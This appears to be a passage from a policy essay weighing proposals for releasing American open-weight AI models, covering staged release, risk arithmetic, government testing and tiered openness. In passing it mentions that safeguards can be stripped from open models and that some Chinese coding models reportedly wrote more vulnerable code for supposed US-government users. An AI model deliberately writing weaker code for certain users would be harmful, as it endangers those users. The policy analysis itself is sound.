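A delay lets a developer learn from a model's use before publishing it. NTIA describes staged release this way, with time at each stage for safety research and for risks to appear. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80% chance that its model adds no risk of catastrophe and a 20% chance that it adds 1%. The average added risk is 0.2%, so publishing immediately has a net value of zero in the example above. If a year of hosted use would show which is true, the laboratory could wait and publish only if the model adds no such risk. Even if the delay halved all the ordinary gains and harms, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4. A year of use behind filters may not reveal that much. But Chinese open models would probably have caught up by then, so the release would give attackers little new, while outsiders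 could examine a former frontier model.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that any reason for the government to check closed models applies to open ones as well. It acknowledges the objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so testing those safeguards before release proves little. That is a good objection to testing the model as released, but a government laboratory could test it after removing its refusals and training it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result would still hold after release.

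Congress has considered paying for such work. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, a House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which came from the same draft, would require independent organisations to review developers of the most capable systems. Saxena reported in mid-September that one of the draft's two authors hoped for a hearing in November.

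Funded private access helps research on frontier models most. The government could pay for the staff and secure interfaces that developers find expensive, and have an independent panel choose the researchers and guarantee their right to publish. This would remove two of the main weaknesses of today's programmes, but not the obstacles to replication. Vetted access would also help defenders whose contracts allow them to send evidence off-site.

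Computing grants, fully open models below the frontier and private access to frontier models would together keep most of the research gain at little added risk. They would do less for defenders who need a strong model on their own machines and are not allowed to use a Chinese one. The best option for these defenders is probably an older or specialised American model, tested before release. Pushing for the quick release of the strongest possible American weights would also serve them, but it would help attackers more than any of the other options.

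### The case for each proposal

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against restriction. It holds that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, and that people should be able to choose between them for different purposes. It sees a greater danger at present that the government will favour one kind, lose the competition that open models bring, and gain more power over what people can do with AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics fear safety rules will protect the largest companies from competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open models the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

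Cato's argument is strong against a ban, which would remove benefits that people already have while leaving Chinese models available. It is a weaker argument for promotion, because Cato warns against policy that overly favours one type of model, and a large subsidy for open weights would do that too.

The Manhattan Institute would offer antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases that have passed independent risk evaluations. It expects competition among companies hosting these models to keep prices near the cost of computing. It also says gpt-oss equalled or beat every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking in CAISI's 2025 tests, which suggests that American open models can offer defenders a security benefit that attackers have no use for. It cites Booz Allen tests in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the American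 government.

The plan's main strength is that it ties promotion to testing, so it could improve releases that would have happened anyway. Its weakness is that the models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives yet safe enough to publish, a range the institute concedes is narrow. In biology and cybersecurity, it may sometimes be impossible to meet both requirements, since a model that finds flaws better than every Chinese one will also interest attackers. The schedule therefore needs to include a real option to refuse a release, even after a laboratory has received its legal protection.

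In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) starts from the fact that powerful open models will spread whatever America does. He argues that the country has the researchers and the computing capacity, an estimated 75% of the world's total, to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. He thinks it should share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that having its own frontier open models would make an American offer of joint safety rules look less like an attempt to hold China back.

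His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay for open models that meet published performance and safety standards, and pays only on delivery. He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to host a model themselves, and closed laboratories to sell the right to train on their models' outputs. He thinks the commitment would have to be tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would fund CAISI for 100 years at the level in the House draft.

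A safer American model wouldn't make a criminal less dangerous, because he can pick the most dangerous model available. Hedlin's plan would reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the safeguards too. Z.ai's part in the risk framework suggests this is possible, but the safeguards don't yet exist in the form the plan needs, especially for hacking. A payment that depends on safety would at least give developers a reason to work on them.

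In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness. A risk assessment and the developer's evidence of safety would determine a model's tier before release. They point out that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed for extra tests. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models without presenting comparable tests. Under the proposed tiers, small models could remain freely available, while developers might share the weights of the most capable ones only with verified users.

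Tiers fit the arithmetic best because they become stricter as c grows, but enforcing them is harder. Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked. An American rule also would not bind Chinese developers, so strict tiers could leave researchers and defenders with Chinese models at the top level while reducing the risk only slightly.

### The disagreement about facts

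These proposals differ mainly over how much another capable American model would add to what a dangerous person can already do. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* takes the optimistic view. It argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the main obstacles to building weapons such as engineered viruses are practical skill and materials, and it adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever Washington decides. If that is right, the added risk c is close to zero and a government can promote open models freely. Özcan and colleagues reply that future models are very likely to help people of average expertise, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety.

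People also disagree because their values differ. Before NTIA's report, CSET observed that people fill gaps in the evidence according to what they care about most, and that some who favour publishing today's models would oppose publishing much stronger ones. Two people who agree that c is 0.1% could still disagree about whether a catastrophe should count for 500 or 5,000.

Experiments could test some of the disputed facts. Before each major release, a testing centre could train the new American model and the strongest Chinese one for harm, using the same effort and tools, and publish the difference. OpenAI's 2025 study did not make this comparison. How far physical barriers protect people is harder to measure, but a larger laboratory trial would help. Hong and colleagues found a 6.6% success rate among novices without AI. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times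 as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.
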